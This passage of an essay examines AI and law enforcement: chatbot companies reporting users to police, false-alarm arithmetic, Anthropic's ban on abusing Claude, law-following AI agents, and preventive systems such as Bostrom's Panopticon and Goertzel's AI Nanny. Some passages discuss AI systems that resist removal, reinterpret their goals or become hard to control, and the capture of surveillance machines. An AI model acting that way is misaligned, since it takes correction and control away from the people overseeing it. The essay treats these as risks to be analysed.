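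OpenAI cited a Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Over two months, a 36-year-old farmer had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was developing a plan or playing out a story.

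Anthropic also reports users. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages and its reviewers reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge of making a written threat. She said she used AI like a "diary". The sheriff warned other users that they were never truly anonymous.

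Unlike a threat posted in public, which frightens people even if its author doesn't mean it, a threat in a diary frightens nobody until someone else reads it. Almost the only reason to arrest the diary's author is therefore what she might do. The reported purchase of a gun gave the police good reason to check, but it didn't settle whether her words deserved a felony charge. Her answer about the diary is relevant to that question.

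### False alarms among a billion users

Reviewers have to find a very small number of dangerous people among a very large number of harmless ones. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users, and that in one year 1,000 of them use it while seriously planning to kill someone. The software flags 99 per cent of these people and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else. The share of flagged users who are dangerous is

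b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all users who are dangerous (one in a million), d is the chance that the software flags a dangerous user, and f is the chance that it flags a harmless one. The software flags 990 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous.

Human reviewers can improve on this, but they must also choose a threshold. The following outcomes are invented, but they show the choice:

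| Review standard | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are right | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 891 | 10,000 | 8% | 109 |
| Middling | 693 | 1,000 | 41% | 307 |
| Strict | 396 | 100 | 80% | 604 |

A company that wants most of its reports to be right has to set a strict threshold for reporting users, and so will miss many dangerous people. OpenAI's threshold was stricter in June 2025 than it is now.

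At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year. That could be too many or too few, depending on how many users are dangerous. If 1,000 were, OpenAI would miss at least 200 of them. If only 100 were, at least 700 of the referrals would concern harmless people.

Alarming words are much more common than violence. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Most of them will not die by suicide. OpenAI directs people at risk of harming themselves to crisis services, and its rule on notifying the police applies to harm to others.

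Reviewing these flags also takes a lot of work. Spending ten minutes on each of the million flagged users would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff. If the software wrongly flags one user in a thousand each week rather than each year, the company needs more than 5,000 staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with millions of messages, and a former reviewer who felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

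Reporting can be right despite a high rate of false alarms, because people die when threats go unreported. Of 100 referrals in the lenient row, about 8 concern dangerous people. If the police prevent a killing in a quarter of those cases, they prevent two killings and make 92 unnecessary visits, or 46 for each killing prevented. Most people would probably accept 46 awkward doorstep conversations to prevent one killing, but far fewer would accept jailing 46 harmless people for 54 days each. So the best threshold for reporting depends on how the police respond, and a chatbot company has little control over that, especially in other countries.

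Reporting may also drive users away. Someone who fears the police may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that would have urged him to get help, and turn instead to a modified model on his own computer. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If the most determined people leave first, the flagged conversations will increasingly come from people who were never dangerous.

### Cruelty to the chatbot

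On 12 November 2026 Anthropic began to enforce a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases. Users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research.

Nobody knows whether a user who breaks this rule has a victim. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". If Claude can suffer, cruelty to it may be a harm that Mill's principle could cover if extended beyond human beings. If Claude feels nothing, the ban punishes something much closer to a morals offence.

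The best argument for the ban is that it prevents a possible harm while barely restricting users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to torment a chatbot for hours. Its defenders need to explain why Claude is more likely to be harmed than a video game character, since the same argument might seem to protect those characters too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, believes that AI systems are not conscious. He warns that models trained to think their welfare matters will become very hard to control (TechSpot, 2026). His warning is a better objection to that training than to a rule about how users behave.

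Enforcement is also unusual because the possible victim is present at every offence and the company can keep a record of it. But a complaint from Claude would be weak evidence of suffering, because Anthropic's training shapes how Claude describes itself. A banned user can also download an open model and treat it as he likes. If such models can suffer, the ban may move some of the cruelty to private computers, where nobody else would see it.

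## Enforcing every rule every time

A user who torments a downloaded model on his own computer escapes punishment because nobody is watching him. But cameras, phone records and AI systems that can search the footage and records have made it much cheaper to watch people. Perfect enforcement means detecting and punishing, or blocking, every breach of a rule. No government has come close to enforcing a whole legal code this way. Perfect enforcement would remove some of the worst features of past enforcement, but it might also remove one of the ways bad laws get changed.

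### Punishing a breach and making it impossible

The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, contrasts the policing of Prohibition with a discovery made a few years after repeal. Several workers at a chemical plant complained that alcohol was making them sick, and most stopped drinking. The cause was disulfiram, a chemical used in making rubber, which doctors now prescribe to alcoholics as Antabuse. Calo asks whether federal agents would have put disulfiram in Chicago's water supply if they had known about it in time. He thinks they probably would not have, because enforcing a law that way would not have occurred to them.

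Strictly speaking, disulfiram punishes drinkers instead of stopping them, since anyone willing to be sick can still drink. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, makes a similar distinction between two ways of slowing traffic. A driver can drive fast over a speed bump if he doesn't mind damaging his car, but he can't override a device that slows the car automatically.

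The difference matters most when someone has a good reason to break the rule. *The right to break the law* (Custers, 2023) gives the example of a man who speeds because his wife's waters have just broken. A court can cancel the fine if a camera catches him, but it can't help him if his car can't exceed the speed limit.

### The case for perfect enforcement

A machine that noticed every breach and treated all offenders alike would end selective enforcement. The lords who gambled indoors in 1709 would have paid the same fines as people who gambled in the street. Bribery would also become harder, because the machine couldn't let some offenders off in exchange for money.

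Penalties could also fall. By the arithmetic of deterrence, a government that catches nearly everyone can punish mildly and deter as much as before. It would have to lower penalties, because legislators set today's on the assumption that most offenders get away. In an experiment by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, described in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), a system that kept sampling a car's speed could have issued a typical driver more than 500 tickets in an hour's commute. Suppose the police now catch him on one trip in a hundred and fine him £100, so that speeding costs him £1 a trip on average. With the automated system, 500 tickets at £100 each would cost him £50,000 a trip. To keep the cost at £1, each ticket would have to be for a fifth of a penny.

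*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016) describes further advantages. The essay is written as a speech given in 2031 by a designer of "the Watcher", an imaginary machine that reports the perpetrator of almost every crime. The police no longer need to break down doors, search people in the street or pressure informers. People who are wrongly accused can use the machine to clear their names.

But enforcing a bad law accurately and equally may be worse than enforcing it carelessly. In 1726, an AI system could have established whether Gabriel Laurence had broken England's sodomy law without relying on an accomplice who testified to save his own life. But it would also have led to the hanging of every other man in England who had broken that law.

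### Whether people would repeal the laws they felt

Supporters of perfect enforcement reply that such a law would not last. Re quotes the law professor Jane Bambauer, who argues that legislators would revisit an irrational law if a senator's daughter were as likely to be caught as anyone else. The lawyer Steven Foster makes the same argument in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, before rejecting perfect enforcement on other grounds. He expects that if cameras caught every car going one mile an hour over the speed limit, voters would complain and their representatives would raise it.

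This argument works best for rules that most people break. If nine drivers in ten speed, perfect enforcement annoys a majority, but if one adult in fifty breaks a law on sex, the other forty-nine are unaffected and some may be pleased. Even an annoyed majority may oppose the enforcement rather than the rule. In 2018 the Iowa Senate voted to ban traffic cameras. Supporters of the ban objected to the cameras, not the speed limits. According to Custers, they thought that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence.

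Re's story suggests other ways the pressure for repeal could fail. At first the Watcher looks only for terrorism and violent crime. A week later fraudsters escape with people's retirement savings, and legislators add other serious offences. Soon it reports almost everything. On its first day it identifies far more offenders than the police can arrest, as Iran's cameras did with unveiled women. The designer expects this to discredit the drug laws. But the offenders' names appear online, which leaves them too disgraced to campaign for reform. Rich offenders ask prosecutors for mercy rather than legislators for new laws. Many people stop offending because they know the machine has detected them, and the police can then punish a larger share of those who continue.

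Some of the steps in this story have precedents, though the story itself is not evidence. When Americans evaded Prohibition, Congress first responded with longer sentences. In García-Jimeno's model, strict enforcement turned voters against the ban sooner, but only because it led to more killings. If a machine had stopped every bootlegger, no gangs would have fought over territory, and voters would have had one less reason to want repeal.

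### Lawbreaking and legal reform

Custers argues that legal systems need some lawbreaking to develop. He compares them to species, which adapt because mutations produce variety and natural selection keeps what suits the environment. In law, breaches and lenient decisions supply the variety, and courts and legislators select from it. Custers accepts that most mutations are harmful. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should not help people break the law even where lawbreaking is normal, similarly observes that most lawbreaking is self-interested, such as fraud, theft and bribery. So Custers needs to claim only that a few breaches are valuable and that nobody can reliably pick them out in advance.

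One of Custers's examples is blasphemy. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and many have since repealed them. People who published blasphemous books were easy to detect, but officials decided to leave them alone. They could have made the same decision if a machine had reported every case. This fits Custers's recommendation that police and judges should be free not to enforce the law, provided they explain why. He does not want citizens to have a right to break it.

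The repeal of sodomy laws is a harder test, because the conduct was private and officials usually did not know about it. Still, much of the pressure for reform came from cases the police had detected. In England, the number of men in prison helped to prompt the Wolfenden inquiry. Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had gone to prison in 1954, gave evidence to it as an openly homosexual man. In Texas in 1998, police answering a false report of a gunman entered John Lawrence's flat and charged him and another man with sodomy. On their appeal, the Supreme Court struck down the Texas law in 2003, along with those of a dozen other states. Such laws had probably lasted so long partly because the police seldom enforced them in private homes, which left few defendants to challenge them.

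Undetected breaches mattered too. Suppose 300,000 men in England and Wales were breaking the law in the mid-1950s. About 1,000 went to prison each year, so each man's yearly risk was around one in 300, low enough for many to form lasting relationships, find others like themselves and eventually organise. The prisons held little more than 20,000 people, so if the government had identified all 300,000 men, it could not have locked them up. It would have had to change the law, choose whom to punish, or rely on fear to make most of them stop. If fear had worked, there would have been few prisoners to embarrass the government and few couples whose lives gave people reason to doubt Devlin's warnings.

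Yet secrecy also slowed reform. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, who cast the deciding vote, told one of his law clerks, who was gay, that he had never met a homosexual. Powell later said that his vote had probably been a mistake. Knowing gay men could not change people's minds if those men kept their lives hidden, but men could be open only where they had little to fear from the police.

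Reformers also had evidence from France, which had dropped its sodomy law in 1791 without society collapsing. Reform therefore did not require people to break the law undetected. Punishing every breach would probably have delayed reform, though nobody can say by how long, because fewer people would have been free to ask for it.

Blocking every breach would have been worse for reformers, because it prevents open protest as well as secret lawbreaking. Rosa Parks openly refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955, and her arrest set off the Montgomery bus boycott. Calo imagines a world where Parks cannot reach the front of the bus and the tax that Henry David Thoreau refused to pay comes straight out of his wages. Very fast punishment could have a similar effect. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents might penalise people who challenge a law before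 a court can hear them. None of this is a reason to leave murder possible, since nobody expects a murderer to show that the law against it is mistaken.

### Deliberate inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues want to keep enforcement imperfect. They divide it into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one stage should preserve human work at another. In Modesto, California, police officer Steve Silva checked about forty cases a day from the city's red-light cameras and rejected about a fifth of them. He dismissed cases when he couldn't identify the driver, when a large vehicle blocked the view, or when the car had only just crossed the line.

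Most of these decisions corrected poor evidence, and better cameras would make many of them unnecessary. They are a good reason to check a machine's work, but not to enforce rules slowly, which protects burglars as much as protesters. In Re's story, somebody proposes that the Watcher report only one crime in three, and the designer asks his audience to imagine explaining that lottery to the victims. Human discretion also brings back unequal treatment. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research on how police stereotypes affect minority drivers.

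Re's story ends with a more promising arrangement, in which the machine establishes the facts and people show mercy in public. Since guilt is rarely in doubt, defence lawyers argue to juries that the punishment is too harsh or the law is foolish. Juries start acquitting, and legislatures reduce mandatory sentences to get convictions again. This arrangement keeps the legal variety that Custers values without anyone having to escape notice.

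Automated enforcement works only if defendants can challenge the machine. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, point out that American courts have often refused to let drivers examine the software in breath-testing devices, even though some courts have found serious flaws in the devices. AI could make the rules hard to examine too, through "microdirectives", which are instructions that a computer works out for one person in one situation. Günther quotes an example in which a driver with twelve years' experience has a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3.27 p.m.

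Günther objects that citizens would not know what the state demanded of anyone else, so they could no longer put themselves in one another's place. This damages the most attractive part of the case for perfect enforcement. People can't tell whether a machine treats them equally if everyone has a different rule, and they are unlikely to join a campaign against a rule that applies to only one person.

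Günther also fears that people who never have to decide whether to obey will lose the capacity for moral judgement. He offers no measurements, and people who live with door locks still seem to know that burglary is wrong. He accepts that a device that stops a drunk driver from starting a car can be reasonable, and thinks the danger depends on how much of life such devices control.

### AI agents that follow the law

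Nearly perfect enforcement could arrive without a Watcher. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Such an agent would refuse an unlawful task even if its user insisted.

Such agents would also enforce the law on their users. A business owner who wants to hide income needs someone to write a false invoice, someone to make the payment and someone to prepare the tax return. If AI agents do all three jobs, any of them can refuse. Suppose each one misses one unlawful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the scheme gets past all of them once in a thousand attempts. But Kolt expects most agents to run on a handful of underlying models, so a request that gets past one may well get past the others. The scheme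 could succeed as often as one time in ten.

The owner can still do the work himself, but that becomes harder as people lose the skills and offices stop accepting paper. Custers notes that Dutch businesses already have to file their tax returns online. Once most work passes through AI agents, an agent's refusal nearly blocks the act without a fine or a trial, and no parliament has to vote to introduce such a system. This would strengthen bad laws as much as good ones. In 1955, when sex between men was a crime in England, an agent that followed English law might have refused to help two men rent a one-bedroom flat.

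Much therefore depends on which laws the agents follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, limits the proposal to a defined set of laws and says that AI need not obey every law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) adds that someone must decide which country's law applies. It could be the law where the agent operates, where its developer or user is based, or where the people it affects live. If an Iranian woman asked an American company's agent how to avoid the headscarf patrols, the answer would depend on that choice. Developers have not gone as far as O'Keefe and colleagues would like. Kolt points out that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints", or absolute rules, in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

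### Corruption among those who control the machine

The people who decide which rules a camera enforces, whom it exempts and who may see its records can take bribes, even though the camera can't. A New York brothel keeper in 1971 had to pay a group of officers every month. Under automated enforcement, she might need to pay only the administrator who keeps the list of exempt addresses.

A small group can also keep a secret more easily. Suppose protecting an illegal business across a city requires the silence of 500 police officers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the scheme. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 per cent. If the scheme needs only five administrators, the chance that it stays secret is 95 per cent. Automation may therefore replace many small bribes with a few large ones that are less likely to be exposed.

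The designer in Re's story sees little danger of abuse, because tampering with the Watcher is a crime and the Watcher reports crimes. This might catch a corrupt administrator, as long as someone outside his control receives the report, but it would not catch legislators who exempt themselves, since a lawful exemption is not a crime. The Watcher's other safeguards look more useful. Auditors examine its reasoning, officials stage mock crimes to test it, and it publishes nearly all its findings within three days. Journalists could then notice if it never reported anyone from a particular district or profession. But publication also shames everyone named, as London's Black Lists were meant to do.

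Those in charge of enforcing a rule can profit from it legally. Hartzog and colleagues report that Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light cameras in 2013, and they cite an article accusing American states of manipulating the length of yellow lights to make money. A city that depends on such fines benefits when drivers keep breaking the rule. Kolt warns that AI companies could have their agents enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business, and that authoritarian governments could use agents to suppress dissent.

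Agents that follow the law would offer some protection against this, because officials who abuse their power usually need help. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, whatever their instructions, before giving them official power. Such an agent would refuse a police chief's illegal order to delete the records of a friend's offences, which a frightened clerk might obey. But if the government first made the deletion legal, the agent would carry it out, even though a clerk might still refuse because he thought it wrong.

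## Proposals for machines that stop grave wrongs before they happen

Punishing a murderer doesn't help the person he killed, so someone who would hate a machine that enforced every parking rule might still want one that made murder impossible. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined such a machine in 2012 and called it the God Machine. Other writers have proposed less fanciful systems to stop terrorists from destroying cities or to keep dangerous technology under control.

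### The God Machine

The God Machine is a hypothetical computer that monitors every human mind and can alter a thought within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. If a man is about to decide to kill his business partner, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea. It does the same to would-be torturers and rapists. It leaves shoplifters alone, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only to prevent a greater evil.

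Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, doubt that anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They want to know whether people who recoil from the idea have a good reason to. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Murder, torture and rape harm their victims so badly that preventing them can justify some loss of freedom.
2. The law already forbids these acts, so the machine only makes impossible what nobody was entitled to do.
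3. People who never decide to commit such an act still act for their own reasons, so they are as free and as praiseworthy as before.
4. People who do decide to commit one lose the freedom to go through with it, but that freedom is worth very little beside the harm to the victim.
5. The machine leaves everyone free in other matters, including lesser wrongs.
6. Therefore the world would be better with the machine, if it worked as described.

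Mill's harm principle supports the first step, and few critics dispute it. The comparison with the law comes from the 2012 article, which *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes. Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further than any law, since people can break a law and face the consequences. Most of the debate since then has been about whether people are still free if they can't choose to commit grave wrongs.

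### The freedom to fall

The claim that law-abiding people lose nothing relies on a thought experiment that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones plans to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if he hesitates. Jones shoots Smith without hesitating, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully to blame. Persson and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to good conduct, arguing that you deserve full credit if you decide to do right without help, even if a device in your brain would have stopped you from deciding to do wrong.

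In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the British bioethicist John Harris had already attacked proposals to improve people's morals with drugs or brain surgery. He quoted John Milton, whose God makes human beings able to resist sin "though free to fall". Harris argued that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", because a person without this freedom cannot choose to be good.

In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris added that people can lose something valuable without ever trying to use it. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you are less free even if you never travel. If the God Machine replaced a dying man's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills, he would lose the power to end his life, even if he died naturally without finding out.

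These examples show that an unused option can have value. But a passport has good uses, and its owner might want to travel next year. The ability to murder is worth almost nothing to someone who will never want to, except perhaps in self-defence. So people under the God Machine would lose some freedom, as Harris says, but could still deserve credit for what they do, as Persson and Savulescu say.

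Diéguez and Véliz defend moral improvement differently in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*. Homicide has become much rarer in Europe over recent centuries, partly because of better education and living standards, and nobody thinks Europeans are less free as a result. This answers Harris's worry about improving people's character well. It is a weaker defence of the God Machine, because education made murder unattractive to most people without making it impossible for anyone.

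Persson and Savulescu concede that a device like the one in Frankfurt's story does not make anyone morally better, because it doesn't improve their motives. The same must be true of the God Machine, which is such a device applied to everybody. In 2008 they had argued for compulsory moral enhancement because one person with a modern weapon could kill a vast number of people. Harris points out that better motives can't guarantee that nobody will ever do this. A machine that controls decisions could guarantee that, but only by making people comply without conviction.

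Harris also objected that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from theft and tax evasion. They cite Dostoevsky's character Ivan Karamazov, who asks why a child should be tortured so that others may know good and evil. Their reply is convincing for acts as bad as torturing a child.

Another problem is that the machine works in secret. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people could no longer tell when anyone, including themselves, deserved praise for not committing a terrible act. Secrecy would also hide the machine's errors. If it mistook a surgeon's decision to operate for a decision to stab someone, she would forget about the operation. Her patient might die, and she could not complain because she would not know that the machine had intervened. The London informers of the 1690s, by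 contrast, left signed warrants that somebody could check.

### Who controls the list

Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), thinks the main danger is political. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any moment. Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates everyone in the same way, because the methods it uses on murderers would work on anybody.

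The comparison is strongest if somebody can redirect the machine at will. In Pettit's view, a law that citizens control can restrict them without dominating them, so much depends on who decides which acts the machine blocks. Sparrow warns that any real programme to improve people's morals would have to take sides on disputed moral questions, and that even a democratic one would impose the majority's view on the minority. A dictator could use the same technology to make people docile, which is probably easier than making them good. Sparrow also argues that a society would need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect one another's rights before it could trust its government with such a technology, and that such a society would probably not need it.

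Persson and Savulescu answer that an elected assembly could review the list. It could add borderline acts, and would have more reason to add one if people started committing it often. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would always be blocked, and others always permitted. If members were about to vote to change either of these permanent lists, the machine would change their minds.

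They defend this limit on democracy by saying that German voters elected Hitler in 1933. The example is imprecise, since his party never won a majority in a free election and the president appointed him, but elected governments have done terrible things. A permanent ban on torture would have been welcome in Germany in 1933. But the designers' mistakes would be permanent too. If Englishmen had built the machine in 1726, the year Gabriel Laurence was hanged for sodomy, they might well have put sodomy on the permanent list.

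Persson and Savulescu also ask why people who believe that an all-knowing God reads their minds should object to a machine that does so. One answer is that people could bribe the machine's operators, vote to change its list of wrongs or steal its records, but could do none of this to God.

### How the list would grow

Blocking one act pushes people towards others. This displacement only weakened earlier bans, but here it would lengthen the list, because of the rule that common acts are better candidates. A man who can't decide to kill his rival may ruin him with forged evidence instead. If many people did this, the assembly would have a good reason to block forgery, and people would move on to something else.

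The assembly would also correct only the mistakes that make its list of blocked acts longer. Suppose it rules on four borderline acts a year and gets nine in ten right. In fifty years it makes 20 mistakes, say ten harmful acts that it permits and ten harmless ones that it blocks. The harmful acts have victims, who complain until the assembly blocks those acts. The harmless acts stay blocked, because nobody can do them to show that they are harmless, and the people who wanted to do them have forgotten about them.

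Human enforcers have widened their lists without any such machine. Congress stretched the ban on "intoxicating" drinks to cover weak beer, and under Britain's treaties against the slave trade, shackles aboard a ship came to count as evidence. Few would regret the second extension, so widening a list is not always a mistake. But it shows that enforcers who want to stop an act tend to start policing the preparations for it, where innocent and guilty conduct are harder to tell apart, since a ship might carry chains for some other reason.

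Harris fears that the machine might extend the list on its own. It would have to think for itself to tell murder from other killing, and it might then conclude that beauty and sexual pleasure lead people astray. It could respond by ensuring that all children were born blind and unable to feel sexual pleasure. The example is far-fetched, but the dilemma is real, because a machine must be able to interpret its instructions to avoid crude errors, and it may then interpret them in ways its designers never intended.

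### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more urgent reason to prevent crimes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if one could have been made from only glass, metal and a battery.

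His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

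- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

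Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying, even if they are certain to be caught. Persuasion would not do enough either. Bostrom guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely to contain it, halving the number of attackers would prevent catastrophe in about one case in twenty.

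The remaining option is to stop people before they act. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. The police would have to stop 99.99 per cent to reduce that number to about one. A 99 per cent success rate would be a disaster here, whereas naval patrols did a great deal of good by rescuing some 6 per cent of the captives on slave ships.

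Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what such policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to AI software. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them.

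Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output, or $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and save money on police, courts and prisons. But these savings depend on using it against burglary and assault as well as mass murder, so the list of crimes it targets has grown before anyone has built it.

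Watching citizens would not help if the danger came from governments, for example if a new weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would also need an authority able to restrain states. This authority might have to compel states to watch their own citizens, because one country that refused could shelter somebody making a deadly virus. Slave traders similarly protected themselves by sailing under the flags of countries that had no treaty with Britain.

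Bostrom warns that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that people who knew everything was on record might stop saying anything provocative, and that if a world government fell into the wrong hands, nobody outside it could demonstrate a better way to live. He says he has not tried to settle whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

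A system for stopping grave wrongs before they happen would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread online within days. A government could therefore build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever gained control of the system could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. This would make secret abuse harder, although a government that controlled all of those bodies could still use the system as it liked. Iran's police already use phone and vehicle records, which many governments keep for ordinary purposes, to find women without headscarves.

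### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would give the job of stopping grave wrongs to a machine with its own goals. The AI Nanny he describes in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) is smarter than people by about as much as people are smarter than apes. It has access to worldwide surveillance and controls a huge force of robots. It must prevent the development of technologies that threaten its work, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It must also avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

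In his 2012 article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel claims that nobody can halt technology, while individuals can do ever more damage with it and humans are less and less able to keep watch. He thinks a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He also believes that an AI nanny would be easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that could be trusted to transform the world for the better. The nanny would therefore give people time to work out how to build the superhuman AI safely. The article also considers a nanny that would prevent such a transformation for ever.

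The claim that a nanny is easier to build is doubtful. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making the more powerful AI safe. Goertzel partly concedes this. He can't specify the nanny's goals precisely, so he adds the goal of listening to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its other goals, and he accepts that it might misunderstand this one too.

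He also considers what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny took over, but his entire answer is "Oops." Americans repealed national Prohibition after less than fourteen years, while people who regretted the nanny might have to wait two centuries. They could not build a rival to remove it, because one of its goals is to prevent threats to its work.

Goertzel calls his own proposal "odious" and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less so. AI developers have so far discouraged their models from intervening unasked. Anthropic and OpenAI tell theirs not even to report crimes on their own initiative.

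### Old failures in new machines

Each proposal would remove some of the failures that ruined earlier campaigns.

| Failure | God Machine | High-tech Panopticon | AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black market | None in acts it blocks | Possible trade in ways to fool the tags | Little, if its surveillance is complete |
| Bribed officers | No officers | Possible at monitoring stations | No officers, but its builders could keep a secret override |
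| Mistaken list | Errors leave no trace | People know when officers stop them | People may notice but be unable to correct it |
| Capture | Control of every mind | Control of everyone's records | Control of robots and surveillance |
| Growth of the list | By vote, apart from the permanent lists | By government decision | By the machine's reading of its goals |

If nobody can decide to kill for money, there is no market in contract killing, and no gang can grow rich enough from it to corrupt a police force. The Panopticon is more vulnerable to corruption because it only watches people and relies on officers to stop them. Its AI software and human supervisors also watch the officers, which should make bribery riskier, but someone with a recording of an embarrassing conversation could still sell it.

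These machines make the problem of capture worse. A corrupt plainclothesman in New York could sell protection from arrest in his own district, but whoever captured the God Machine could stop people from even deciding to oppose him. Goertzel replies that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, which an AI need not share. That may be true of his AI nanny, but its builders would still be human. He argues that they would avoid giving themselves a secret password because others might suspect it and torture them to get it. But they could respond to that risk by hiding the password well. His other suggestion, to develop the nanny through an open international process, is more promising.

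### What a narrow list can do

Limiting the list to grave acts with clear victims would have prevented some of the worst mistakes in the historical cases. Swearing, drinking at home and going without a headscarf would not qualify. Neither would sex between consenting men, although most Londoners in 1726 probably thought it a grave wrong.

Bostrom's argument supports stopping only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, which is a useful second test. If 99 per cent of people condemn an act, twelve people chosen at random will all condemn it 89 per cent of the time, so the act would usually pass Devlin's test of a jury's agreement. If 90 per cent condemn it, all twelve will do so only 28 per cent of the time. Goertzel's rule is much weaker because it lets the nanny block anything unless a strong majority objects, so it would not protect a minority whose way of life most people cared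 little about.

A machine that stopped only acts with clear victims and near-unanimous condemnation would have allowed the slave trade in 1750, despite its victims, because few Europeans condemned it then. People also disagree about who counts as a victim. Someone who thinks a fetus is a person believes that abortion clinics kill innocent people every day, while others see no victim at all. Because of this disagreement, the machine would not stop abortions, and those who think abortion is murder would say it had failed at its main task.

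Even a ban on killing innocent people leaves hard cases. Suppose the God Machine blocks killing but not beating, and a woman decides to stab a husband who beats her. A jury would hear her story after the stabbing, but the machine would have to decide beforehand whether the husband counts as innocent.

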